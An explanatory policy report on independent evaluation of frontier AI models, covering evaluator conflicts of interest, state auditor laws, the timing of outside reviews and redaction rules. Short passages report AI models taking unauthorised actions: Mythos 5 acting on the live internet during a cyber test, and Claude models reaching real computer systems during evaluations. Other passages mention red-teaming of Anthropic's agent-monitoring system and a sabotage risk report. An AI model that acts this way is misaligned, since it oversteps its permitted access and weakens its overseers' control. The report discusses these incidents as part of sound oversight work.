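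In *The California Report*, Bommasani and colleagues used the history of tobacco to argue for independent scrutiny of AI companies. Cigarette makers had internal evidence that smoking was harmful, but they publicly disputed this and paid for research that helped cast doubt on it. The comparison has limits, since leading AI developers openly warn that their products could be dangerous, but it shows why disclosing who funded a study is not enough. A reader who knew that a tobacco company had paid for a reassuring study would still not have known about the alarming studies in its files.

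### What researchers have to disclose

Medical journals ask for the fullest disclosures. Many use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors list all support for the work itself, with no time limit, and then other ties from the past 36 months. These include grants, consulting fees, travel costs, patents, shares and unpaid positions. The form also covers gifts of equipment, materials and services, so an AI evaluator would probably have to list free tokens.

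Scientists with grants from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, report their interests to their own institution. The main threshold is more than $5,000 from one company over 12 months, including the value of any shares if the company is publicly traded. For a private company, any shareholding counts. The institution decides whether the interest could significantly affect the research and, if so, how to manage it. It might remove the scientist from part of the work or ask someone independent to check the data. Institutions also have to train their researchers. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires new training within 30 days if RAND finds that someone has broken its procedure.

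Machine-learning conferences ask for less detail. NeurIPS, one of the largest, tells authors whose papers are accepted to disclose the funding for their work and their competing interests. None of these rules covers a typical system card, because a developer publishes it without a journal, a conference or a government grant. The state AI laws don't require a developer to disclose what it paid outside evaluators either.

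### Rules for auditors in Illinois and California

Auditors face much stricter rules. The Illinois General Assembly banned a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts.

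Illinois bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor but relies on disclosure for the auditor's staff. The act doesn't define "financial interest". If an auditor also earns $900,000 a year from consulting for the developer, the developer could argue that this is ordinary payment for services, like the audit fees the act allows. The attorney general could reply that the risk of losing that income gives the auditor a financial interest in keeping the developer happy.

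California passed two laws on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and sets standards for their independence. An executive order has since brought the registry's opening forward to 2027, according to Mondaq, but the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. The companion law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations".

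| Subject | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Cannot depend on the result | Reasonable pay allowed | Market-rate pay allowed, but cannot depend on the result |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in either direction | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | State considers how the organisation manages them |
| Developer's former staff | No waiting period | 12 months, if they had a material role in the subject of the audit | No separate waiting period |
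| Jobs with the developer | No specific rule | Auditors cannot seek or accept one during the audit | No specific rule |
| Disclosure | Staff conflicts, in the audit report | No list of conflicts in the audit report | Relevant changes in funding, reported yearly to the state |

Under AB 1405, a person who helped run a developer's safety programme cannot audit it for 12 months after leaving, but an auditor can take a job with the developer the day after finishing the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months too. The final version bans them only from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to apply afterwards breaks no rule, even though that hope could influence the report.

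AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work. If Pell designed Halyard's safety tests, it could not then audit whether those tests met Halyard's legal duties. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the act's.

These auditor rules don't automatically apply to people who test models. Illinois's rules cover only its annual audit, and California's cover only audits of the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". A firm that only tests models could own shares in the developer and earn a bonus for a reassuring score without breaking them.

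SB 813 comes closest to covering testers, because the state will look for expertise in assessing a model's risks, but it applies only to organisations that want the designation. The same firm can do both audits and tests, so readers should check which of the two the independence rules covered. A firm that meets Illinois's standard when it audits a developer in March may have a much closer relationship with that developer when it tests a model in June.

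### Choosing between disclosure, bans and pooled funding

Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't exclude anyone, but the coin-jar experiment is a reason not to rely on it alone. Even when readers know that a tester gets 40% of its income from a developer, nobody can tell them how much to adjust the result.

The easiest ban to apply is one on payment that depends on the result, since an evaluator can do the same work for a fixed fee. OpenAI and SecureBio already follow this rule voluntarily. Barring people who have worked for a frontier developer or owned shares in one has a bigger drawback, because it excludes people who know how these models work. If a state barred all of them, an evaluator might struggle to staff a difficult cyber or biology test.

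The Business Software Alliance (2025) raised a related objection to an early version of AB 1405. It argued that AI auditing was immature and lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources, and that state standards would undermine global ones. It preferred impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. The alliance has an interest in the matter, since its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY.

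The shortage of auditors is a reason to phase rules in, and California delayed its registration requirement from 2027 to 2029. The concern about fragmentation is also partly justified. An auditor with a small shareholding in a developer might be acceptable in California, which prohibits only interests that would impair independence, but not in Illinois, which bans such holdings outright. An auditor whose lead expert left the developer nine months ago could work in Illinois, with a disclosure, but might have to replace that expert in California. A firm that wants to work in both states can follow the stricter rule each time, but it will have fewer staff to choose from.

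SB 813 partly addresses the alliance's point by requiring the state to draw on existing standards and align with them where practicable. It also requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in expertise, but it gives the companies a say in the criteria for organisations that may later assess those companies. A federal law could settle the matter for all states. Under a draft from two members of Congress, a federal centre would license verification organisations and set their conflict-of-interest rules, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

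Pooled funding tries to remove the commercial tie and keep the experts. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, and assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends $20 billion a year, this comes to:

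0.0005 × $20 billion = $10 million

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an assessment of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, so the contribution could pay for up to ten. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has also proposed a framework that would use government or pooled funding and bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer.

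The Gujarat experiment supports the idea, but the fund would need some of the experiment's other features. If developers could reject assessors, an assessor would still have reason to please them. Random assignment from a list of qualified firms would reduce this problem, though a small field might have only two or three teams able to do a particular test. The fund should also pay someone to repeat a sample of the tests. If developers can stop contributing whenever they like, they can still act together to punish unwelcome findings.

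Developers can influence evaluators even without paying them. METR takes no fees from developers but still made allowances to keep their cooperation. A pooled fund would not remove this influence unless developers also had to give its assessors access.

For now, a sensible minimum would be to extend the ban on results-based pay to everyone who tests a model for a transparency report, and to require disclosure of the other ties. Legislators could bar testers with shares from leading or scoring a test, but let them give technical advice. They could reserve pooled funding and random assignment for tests that determine whether a developer can release a model, because a biased result would do the most harm there.

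### A disclosure for Pell Security

Suppose Pell publishes its own report on the Halyard test and includes this statement:

> Halyard, our largest client, paid us a fixed fee of $120,000 for this test. In 2026 it paid us $1.2 million ($900,000 for advice on its network security and $300,000 for testing models), which was 40% of our income of $3 million. It also gave us free use of its models, worth about $200,000 at list prices, and we rely on this access in other projects. Our advisory contract ends on 30 June 2027, and we are negotiating a renewal. Halyard approached us directly, without inviting other bids. Two of its competitors provided another 15% of our income. Pell owns no shares in Halyard, and Halyard owns none in Pell. One of our three testers worked on Halyard's cyber evaluations until May 2026 and owns Halyard shares worth between $50,000 and $100,000. She helped run the attempts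 but did not score them. None of the testers is discussing a job with Halyard. We need Halyard's permission to test its next model before release. We paid a university researcher with no ties to Halyard to rescore all 40 attempts from the logs, and he counted the same six successes.

Pell could have described its dependence on Halyard with several other accurate figures:

- this test as a share of income: 0.12 ÷ 3 = 4%
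- all model testing for Halyard: 0.3 ÷ 3 = 10%
- all payments from Halyard: 1.2 ÷ 3 = 40%
- payments and free model use: (1.2 + 0.2) ÷ (3 + 0.2) ≈ 44%

A firm that wanted to look independent would report the 4%. The 40% is more useful because Halyard could withdraw all of that income, and the 44% is even better if Pell would otherwise have to buy the access. A standard disclosure form should specify which figure to report, or evaluators will each choose their own.

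Pell can lawfully carry out this test, but it would have trouble becoming Halyard's auditor. In California, the tester who left Halyard in May 2026 could not audit its cyber evaluations in February 2027, because only nine months had passed. Pell's income from Halyard might also count as a relationship that impairs its independence. In Illinois, Pell would have to show that its advisory contract was not a financial interest in Halyard, and its report would have to list the tester's shares.

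Readers should not dismiss Pell's result because of these ties. The ties create an incentive for a low score, so the warning that a higher token limit would probably raise the score deserves more trust than a reassurance would. The second scorer makes it unlikely that Pell miscounted the successes, but the 40 logs do not show whether a team with less to lose from a high score would have tried harder to make the model succeed.

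## Fitting outside review into the release schedule

A second team of experts could check whether Pell tried hard enough to make Halyard's model succeed, but Halyard's customers would need the answer before they relied on the model. Scientific journals do this sort of checking through peer review, in which independent experts ask for changes to a paper and advise the editor on whether to publish it. Peer review usually takes months, and AI developers don't wait for it before releasing a model.

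### DeepSeek-R1 and the pace of peer review

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 240 days later, on 17 September. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), this made DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models.

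*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to add technical details, including on its training data and safety. DeepSeek tested R1 and an earlier model, V3, on standard benchmarks and its own tests, and found that open-source models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. Reviewer Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the process allowed others to verify and improve DeepSeek's algorithms. He thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model.

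Other researchers still found gaps. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI governance specialist who wrote a critical commentary on the paper, recommends mandatory documentation of training data, ethics review and independent auditing.

None of this could affect the decision to release R1. Anyone had been able to download the model since January, so DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies in September even if a reviewer had found a serious danger. The safety results could still help people decide whether to keep using R1 and what protections to add.

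Developers now release models much more often than every 240 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5 later that summer, and METR published its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If a journal had started reviewing a paper on Fable 5 in June and taken as long as *Nature* did, the paper would appear in early 2027. On METR's trend, with a doubling about every 110 days, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow more than fourfold in 240 days:

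2^(240 ÷ 110) ≈ 4.5

Peer review is more practical for test methods, which change less often than models do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing methods is most valuable early, while the designers can still change the test. Experts could spend months reviewing the design of a weapons test that a developer then uses on several models. For each new model, a reviewer would only have to check how the testers ran the test and what they concluded.

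### Faster kinds of review

An outside reviewer can publish much sooner by skipping the journal. METR posts its reviews and pre-release evaluations on its own website. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both reviews were quick partly because each covered a single system.

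Government institutes can test a model before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, and publish their own account, but some important findings come later. On 4 August, about two months after the model's release, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cyber test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

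Reviewing a company's whole argument that its models are safe takes longer. Anthropic makes this argument in its risk reports, which can cover several models at once, including some it hasn't released. The company tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that its models would act against the company's interests or its users'. Anthropic published the report on the same day as an internal review and one by METR, which had seen redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was very low. Readers could compare the claims with the criticism straight away, although the models were already in use.

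Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now governs its risk reports. The first two full reports are dated February and August 2026, and the company announced or released Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between them. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a report's coverage can stop up to a month before publication. He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review but had not done so. Anthropic invited METR to review parts of both reports anyway.

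### What METR disputed

METR has described one of these reviews in enough detail to show where the time went. The review covered the part of the February report about "automated R&D", the risk that AI could take over scientific research and speed up dangerous discoveries. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model.

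According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), work officially began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement. This included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of the company's research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had material from an earlier review of Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and final versions on 27 April. The review was published on 8 May, nine weeks after work began.

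The main dispute was over the survey in which Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%, so METR thought the answers did little to show that the risk was very low.

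Five of the 16 employees had at first given some other answer. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

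METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still set its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it also had its own test results, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. A reviewer working before the release could not have used the evidence from public use.

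Anthropic agreed to correct the report's description of the survey. This was a small fix, because staff had already completed the survey without a lower answer option. METR recommended that future surveys offer an option such as "below 1%", use neutral wording and include more people.

In April, before METR published its review, Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Mythos Preview. METR warned in a footnote that the review's conclusions did not apply to that model.

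METR's reviews of the August report took even longer to reach the public. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the report covered models as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July cutoff. By then Anthropic had released both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

In that review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public one about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was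 just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's would have thought the company was further from doubling its pace.

### Who can comment on, delay or block a review

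An outside review can reach readers late, or never, if the developer controls its publication. Publication terms have varied widely, even for work by the same evaluator.

| Review | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | No redactions |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, on four developers, early 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any for use | Minor edits; some supporting details removed |
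| METR on the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Redact any part or veto the whole review | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |
| SecureBio on the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's August report | Refuse approval to publish | Still under way in mid-October |

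Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but removed nothing from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. METR had much deeper access, including interviews with staff, for its study of research pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Reviewers with deeper access reach better-informed conclusions, but they also see more that a company wants to keep secret.

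Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It estimated a twofold speed-up, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't narrow that range without the missing evidence.

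Showing a developer the draft is useful because its staff may notice that the reviewer misread a log or tested the wrong snapshot, or recognise a detail that would help an attacker. Feedback from Anthropic improved the methodology of the misalignment review. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions.

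A veto goes much further than either purpose requires. If a developer can block reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than the rest, and readers can't tell how many were blocked. The terms of METR's February review reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. Anthropic could still have blocked publication, but people would have noticed that the review never appeared. By contrast, no company could veto the *Frontier Risk Report*, but METR let any of them drop out silently.

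A developer can also weaken a review without using its veto. Reviewers who know that a company could block their work may drop a harsh but justified sentence without being asked. Delay can weaken a review just as much, because criticism gets less attention if it is published after the next model's release. A review agreement should therefore set a date after which the reviewer can publish whether or not the developer has replied. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent companies a draft one week before its planned publication date and described this as notice rather than a request for approval.

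Anthropic now plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, while those at the two higher levels can publish without it. METR is at the highest level and SecureBio at the lowest, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

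A reviewer can explain its terms in a few sentences. Suppose Pell finishes testing Halyard's model on 19 February 2027 and publishes its own report on 1 March with this note:

> We sent Halyard our draft on 22 February. It had until 26 February to ask us to correct facts or remove details that would help an attacker. It could not delay or block publication. Halyard requested seven changes. We corrected three facts and removed one step of an attack. We rejected the other three requests, including one to describe the model's 15% success rate as "low". The changes did not affect our conclusions, none of which depends on the removed step.

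The last sentence matters most to readers deciding how much to trust the report. If a conclusion did depend on the missing step, Pell should say which one and offer to show the evidence to another qualified reviewer.

### Choosing when the review happens

Review before release makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo. A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, so outsiders should examine the safety case first. The same applies when a model may have crossed a danger threshold for the first time, or when its safety depends on a new, untested safeguard.

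If an outside review of Halyard's model took nine weeks, like METR's review of the February report, the reviewers would have to start on 28 December to publish by 1 March, while Halyard was still training the model. Halyard could delay the launch, or have outsiders approve the test methods in advance and save the last three weeks for a narrow check of the results. A rushed review of everything would be worse than either option, because customers might mistake it for a thorough one.

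Halyard could instead **release the model and publish the review by a fixed date**. This is defensible if the model is only slightly more capable than one that outsiders have already reviewed, and if Halyard can withdraw it or add safeguards after release. The reviewer can also use evidence from public use, as METR did for Opus 4.6. Halyard should name the reviewer and the date at launch, and decide in advance which findings would make it restrict the model. It should publish the review even if it has replaced the model by then, since some customers will still be using it and its successor may share its faults.

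Pell's result was too uncertain to rule out a success rate above Halyard's 20% threshold, which is a good reason to review it before release. If Halyard can't wait, it could launch the model with the extra safeguards on and remove them only if the review supports that.

A **preliminary report that the developer later corrects** is most useful after an incident, when the people affected need to know quickly. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests with a quick automated method so that it could report sooner.

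The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR to review. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, reports no further cases as serious as the first four.

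The first report was incomplete, but waiting for the full search would have kept the other three incidents from the public for another six weeks. The prospect of an outside review also helped, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing for it.

This approach is harder to justify for routine tests before a release. A developer chooses its own launch date, so it can usually leave time to finish the tests. If it didn't have to, it could publish reassuring "preliminary" scores at launch and correct them a month later, after most people have stopped paying attention.

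### Corrections and version histories

When a developer changes a report in response to a review, the criticism can confuse later readers, who no longer see the error. To address this, METR published two versions of its review of the February report. The original covered the report as METR had received it, and the updated version took account of the corrections METR expected. An appendix listed the differences, including the complaint about the miscounted survey answer, which METR had dropped from the update. METR advised readers to use the original version of the review. In March, it had also published reviews of both the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

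If METR had published only the updated version, the developer would have looked more careful than it was, while readers given only the original might have thought the error was still there.

Even an accurate report can become misleading when the model or its safeguards change. Brundage and colleagues point out that this can happen within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors list the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Pell could write that its result applies only to release candidate 2, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Halyard would then have to mark the result as out of date if it raised the limit.

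Suppose Halyard learns three weeks after launch that three of Pell's 40 logs had cut off just before the model succeeded. The correct result is 9 successes, or 22.5%, which is above the threshold. Halyard could add this to the top of its report:

> **Correction, 22 March 2027:** The model succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), not 6 (15%). Three logs had cut off early. Pell found the error. The new figure is above our 20% threshold, so we switched on extra safeguards today. The 1 March version remains available.

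Halyard should also send the correction to everyone who received the original, including regulators and large customers. Someone who approved the model for their company on 1 March is unlikely to read the report again.

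## Deciding what may be kept confidential

Pell could refuse Halyard's requests to cut its report, but a developer that writes its own report needs nobody's agreement to make cuts. California, New York and Illinois let the developer choose what to redact, and no official has to approve the redactions before publication. Some redactions protect the public and others protect only the company, but readers can't tell which from a blacked-out paragraph.

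### Four questions for each item

Before withholding anything, whether a single number or a whole set of test prompts, a developer should answer four questions and keep the answers in a log:

1. What harm would publication cause, and to whom? "This is sensitive" is too vague. "Anyone could paste this prompt into the released model and get past its biology filter" is specific enough to check.
2. Would a summary avoid the harm? Often the developer can cut a name or a step and publish the rest of the paragraph.
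3. What is the reason, who agreed to it, and when will someone look at it again?
4. Who should still see the full text?

The answers vary a good deal from one item to the next.

| Item | Harm | What to publish instead | Who sees the full text | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that defeats a safeguard | Attackers could reuse it | That testers found one, and how long it took | The developer, the tester and a government institute | When the developer fixes the flaw |
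| Questions from a weapons test | They could teach someone part of the process | How experts wrote and checked them, with a harmless example | Vetted evaluators | Rarely |
| Questions from a harmless private benchmark | Developers could train models on them | The number of questions and a few samples | Whoever runs the benchmark | When a new test replaces it |
| Technique that gets better work out of a model | Competitors could copy it | The general approach and the hours spent on it | Evaluators, the auditor and regulators | When competitors publish something similar |
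| Bad score on a safety test | Customers may go elsewhere | The score | Everyone | Not applicable |

Developers are most likely to dispute the last row. Losing customers is a real harm to the company, but it happens because they have learned something true about the product. The person who decides on redactions should therefore not be responsible for the launch.

### What makes information a trade secret

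None of the three state AI laws defines "trade secret", so a court would probably turn to existing law. California's trade secrets statute and the federal one have two main requirements. The information must be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it, and the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. New York's courts use an older definition, which covers information that a business uses continuously and generally excludes information about single events.

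A safety score will seldom meet these tests, though a technique for getting better work out of a model can. If Halyard's model scores 56% on a virology test, a competitor can't use that number to build a better model. If the test is public and the model is on sale, anyone can run the test and find out the score. In New York, Halyard would also have to explain why one result is more than a single event.

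Some results are harder to classify, such as those Anthropic redacted from METR's study of the company's research pace. Protecting commercially sensitive details is a commercial reason to redact, but someone who thinks faster AI development is dangerous could also count keeping other developers from going faster as a security reason.

Commercial and security reasons for confidentiality are worth recording separately because they justify different restrictions. A commercial secret is safe with an auditor or regulator who has a duty of confidentiality, and it loses its value as competitors catch up. A dangerous detail can hurt people who have nothing to do with the company, so even officials should hold a copy only if they need one. It may stay dangerous for decades, or only until the developer fixes a flaw. If Halyard logs "security" as the only reason for hiding a technique that is mainly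 valuable to its competitors, it may keep the technique from a regulator who could safely see it.

### What the state laws let developers redact

A California law, SB 53, allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It also allows redactions that federal or state law requires. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the concerns behind it permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The clauses from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly are almost identical to California's.

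The word "necessary" should prevent a developer from redacting a whole page to hide one sentence. But a developer can also omit information without redacting it. If Halyard never mentions an awkward result in the summary of its risk assessments, it has no redaction to explain and no unredacted text to keep under this clause.

All three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that reports eight passes and omits two failures might break that ban, but one that is vague about all ten tests probably would not. The redaction clauses may therefore matter more for longer documents, such as frontier AI frameworks and the audit reports that Illinois will require.

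An Illinois auditor can see much more than the public. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents it has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for a file on biological weapons, though an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of pages of records.

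State officials may see less than the auditor. The developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy of the audit report. They can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that too. The act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the officials' possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. The act creates no routine way for them to get it, though a developer might hand it over voluntarily or the attorney general might try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

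This arrangement limits how many places a dangerous document could leak from. But to learn whether the redactions hid anything important, officials would have to rely on an auditor chosen and paid by the developer, and the act doesn't expressly require the auditor to report on the redactions. Illinois could fix this by requiring the audit report to state in one sentence whether the auditor had read every redacted passage and found each redaction necessary.

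The three states also exempt some of the records they receive from public-records requests.

| Record in the state's possession | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Report from an employee who raises a safety concern | Exempt | Not listed | Exempt |
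| Unredacted audit report | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |
| Auditor's notes and working papers | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |

The Illinois exemption for employee reports appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports made under Section 30 of the act, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read it as the legislators intended.

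An exemption stops the public from demanding a record, but officials can still pass incident reports to other parts of government. The public will get anonymised, combined information about incidents in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a state receives only one or two incident reports in a year, it may be hard to say much about them without identifying the company.

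New York could end up with the most detailed rules on redaction. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act gives a new state office rulemaking power. The office might use it to specify what a developer's explanation of a redaction must include.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's system, in which companies report directly to regulators. Because the EU code allows almost no redactions in a Model Report, the AI Office sees trade secrets that the public does not.

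Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to keep the information they obtain confidential. This protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The article makes exceptions where EU trade-secrets law allows disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

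Article 78 restricts what officials do with information after they receive it. A developer can't use it to justify withholding a test result from the AI Office, which must already keep the result confidential. But outside researchers may never be able to check the office's judgment.

### What courts and regulators have decided about similar claims

Courts haven't yet decided whether an AI developer can keep a safety evaluation result secret. They have considered similar claims from makers of pesticides, cigarettes and drugs, and free-speech objections from technology companies.

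In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered health and safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. The court held that trade secrets in the data were property, which the government cannot take without compensation. Whether publication counted as a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so publishing data from that period could be a taking. Since 1978 the law had allowed the agency to publish health and safety data, so Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted knowing this. Even for data from the protected period, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block publication.

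Developers know in advance that the state AI laws require them to publish summaries of their results, so they would struggle to argue that they expected to keep those summaries secret. A state would have a weaker case if it promised to keep the quarterly summaries of internal risk confidential and later published them. The ruling does not settle whether a test score is a trade secret.

Monsanto also got permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data, whereas an AI developer doesn't need a licence to release a model, and that difference could matter. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish, as an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets. An ingredient list is much more useful to a competitor than a safety score, and the state AI laws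 let developers redact trade secrets, so the case is a better guide to how courts might treat a law with no redaction clause.

Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine, though it suspended most of this work between 2018 and 2023. It generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential. The company proposes redactions and gives its reasons, and the agency decides whether to accept them. Under the state AI laws, the developer decides what to redact, without such a review.

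Another company asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for a study report on PTC Therapeutics' muscular dystrophy drug Translarna, and PTC tried to stop its release. The EMA had agreed to redact some passages, but PTC wanted the whole report kept secret. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against PTC, holding that the EMA did not have to presume the report was confidential. PTC had to show how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests, and the risk had to be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.

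The EU's rules on access to documents also cover the Commission, so someone could ask for a Model Report held by the AI Office. A developer that simply called the whole report confidential would have a weak case under *PTC*. But the court still allowed institutions to presume that some kinds of document are confidential. The Commission could also refuse access in order to protect public security or an investigation. The ruling doesn't require the AI Office to publish anything on its own initiative.

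American companies have also objected to disclosure on free-speech grounds. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

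A law that requires a developer to publish a fact, such as "the model succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts", is easier to defend than one that requires it to publish its judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more like an opinion. However, SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and report conclusions under its own framework, so the state doesn't dictate the categories as it did to X. X's case was about compelled speech and doesn't support the idea that test results are secret property.

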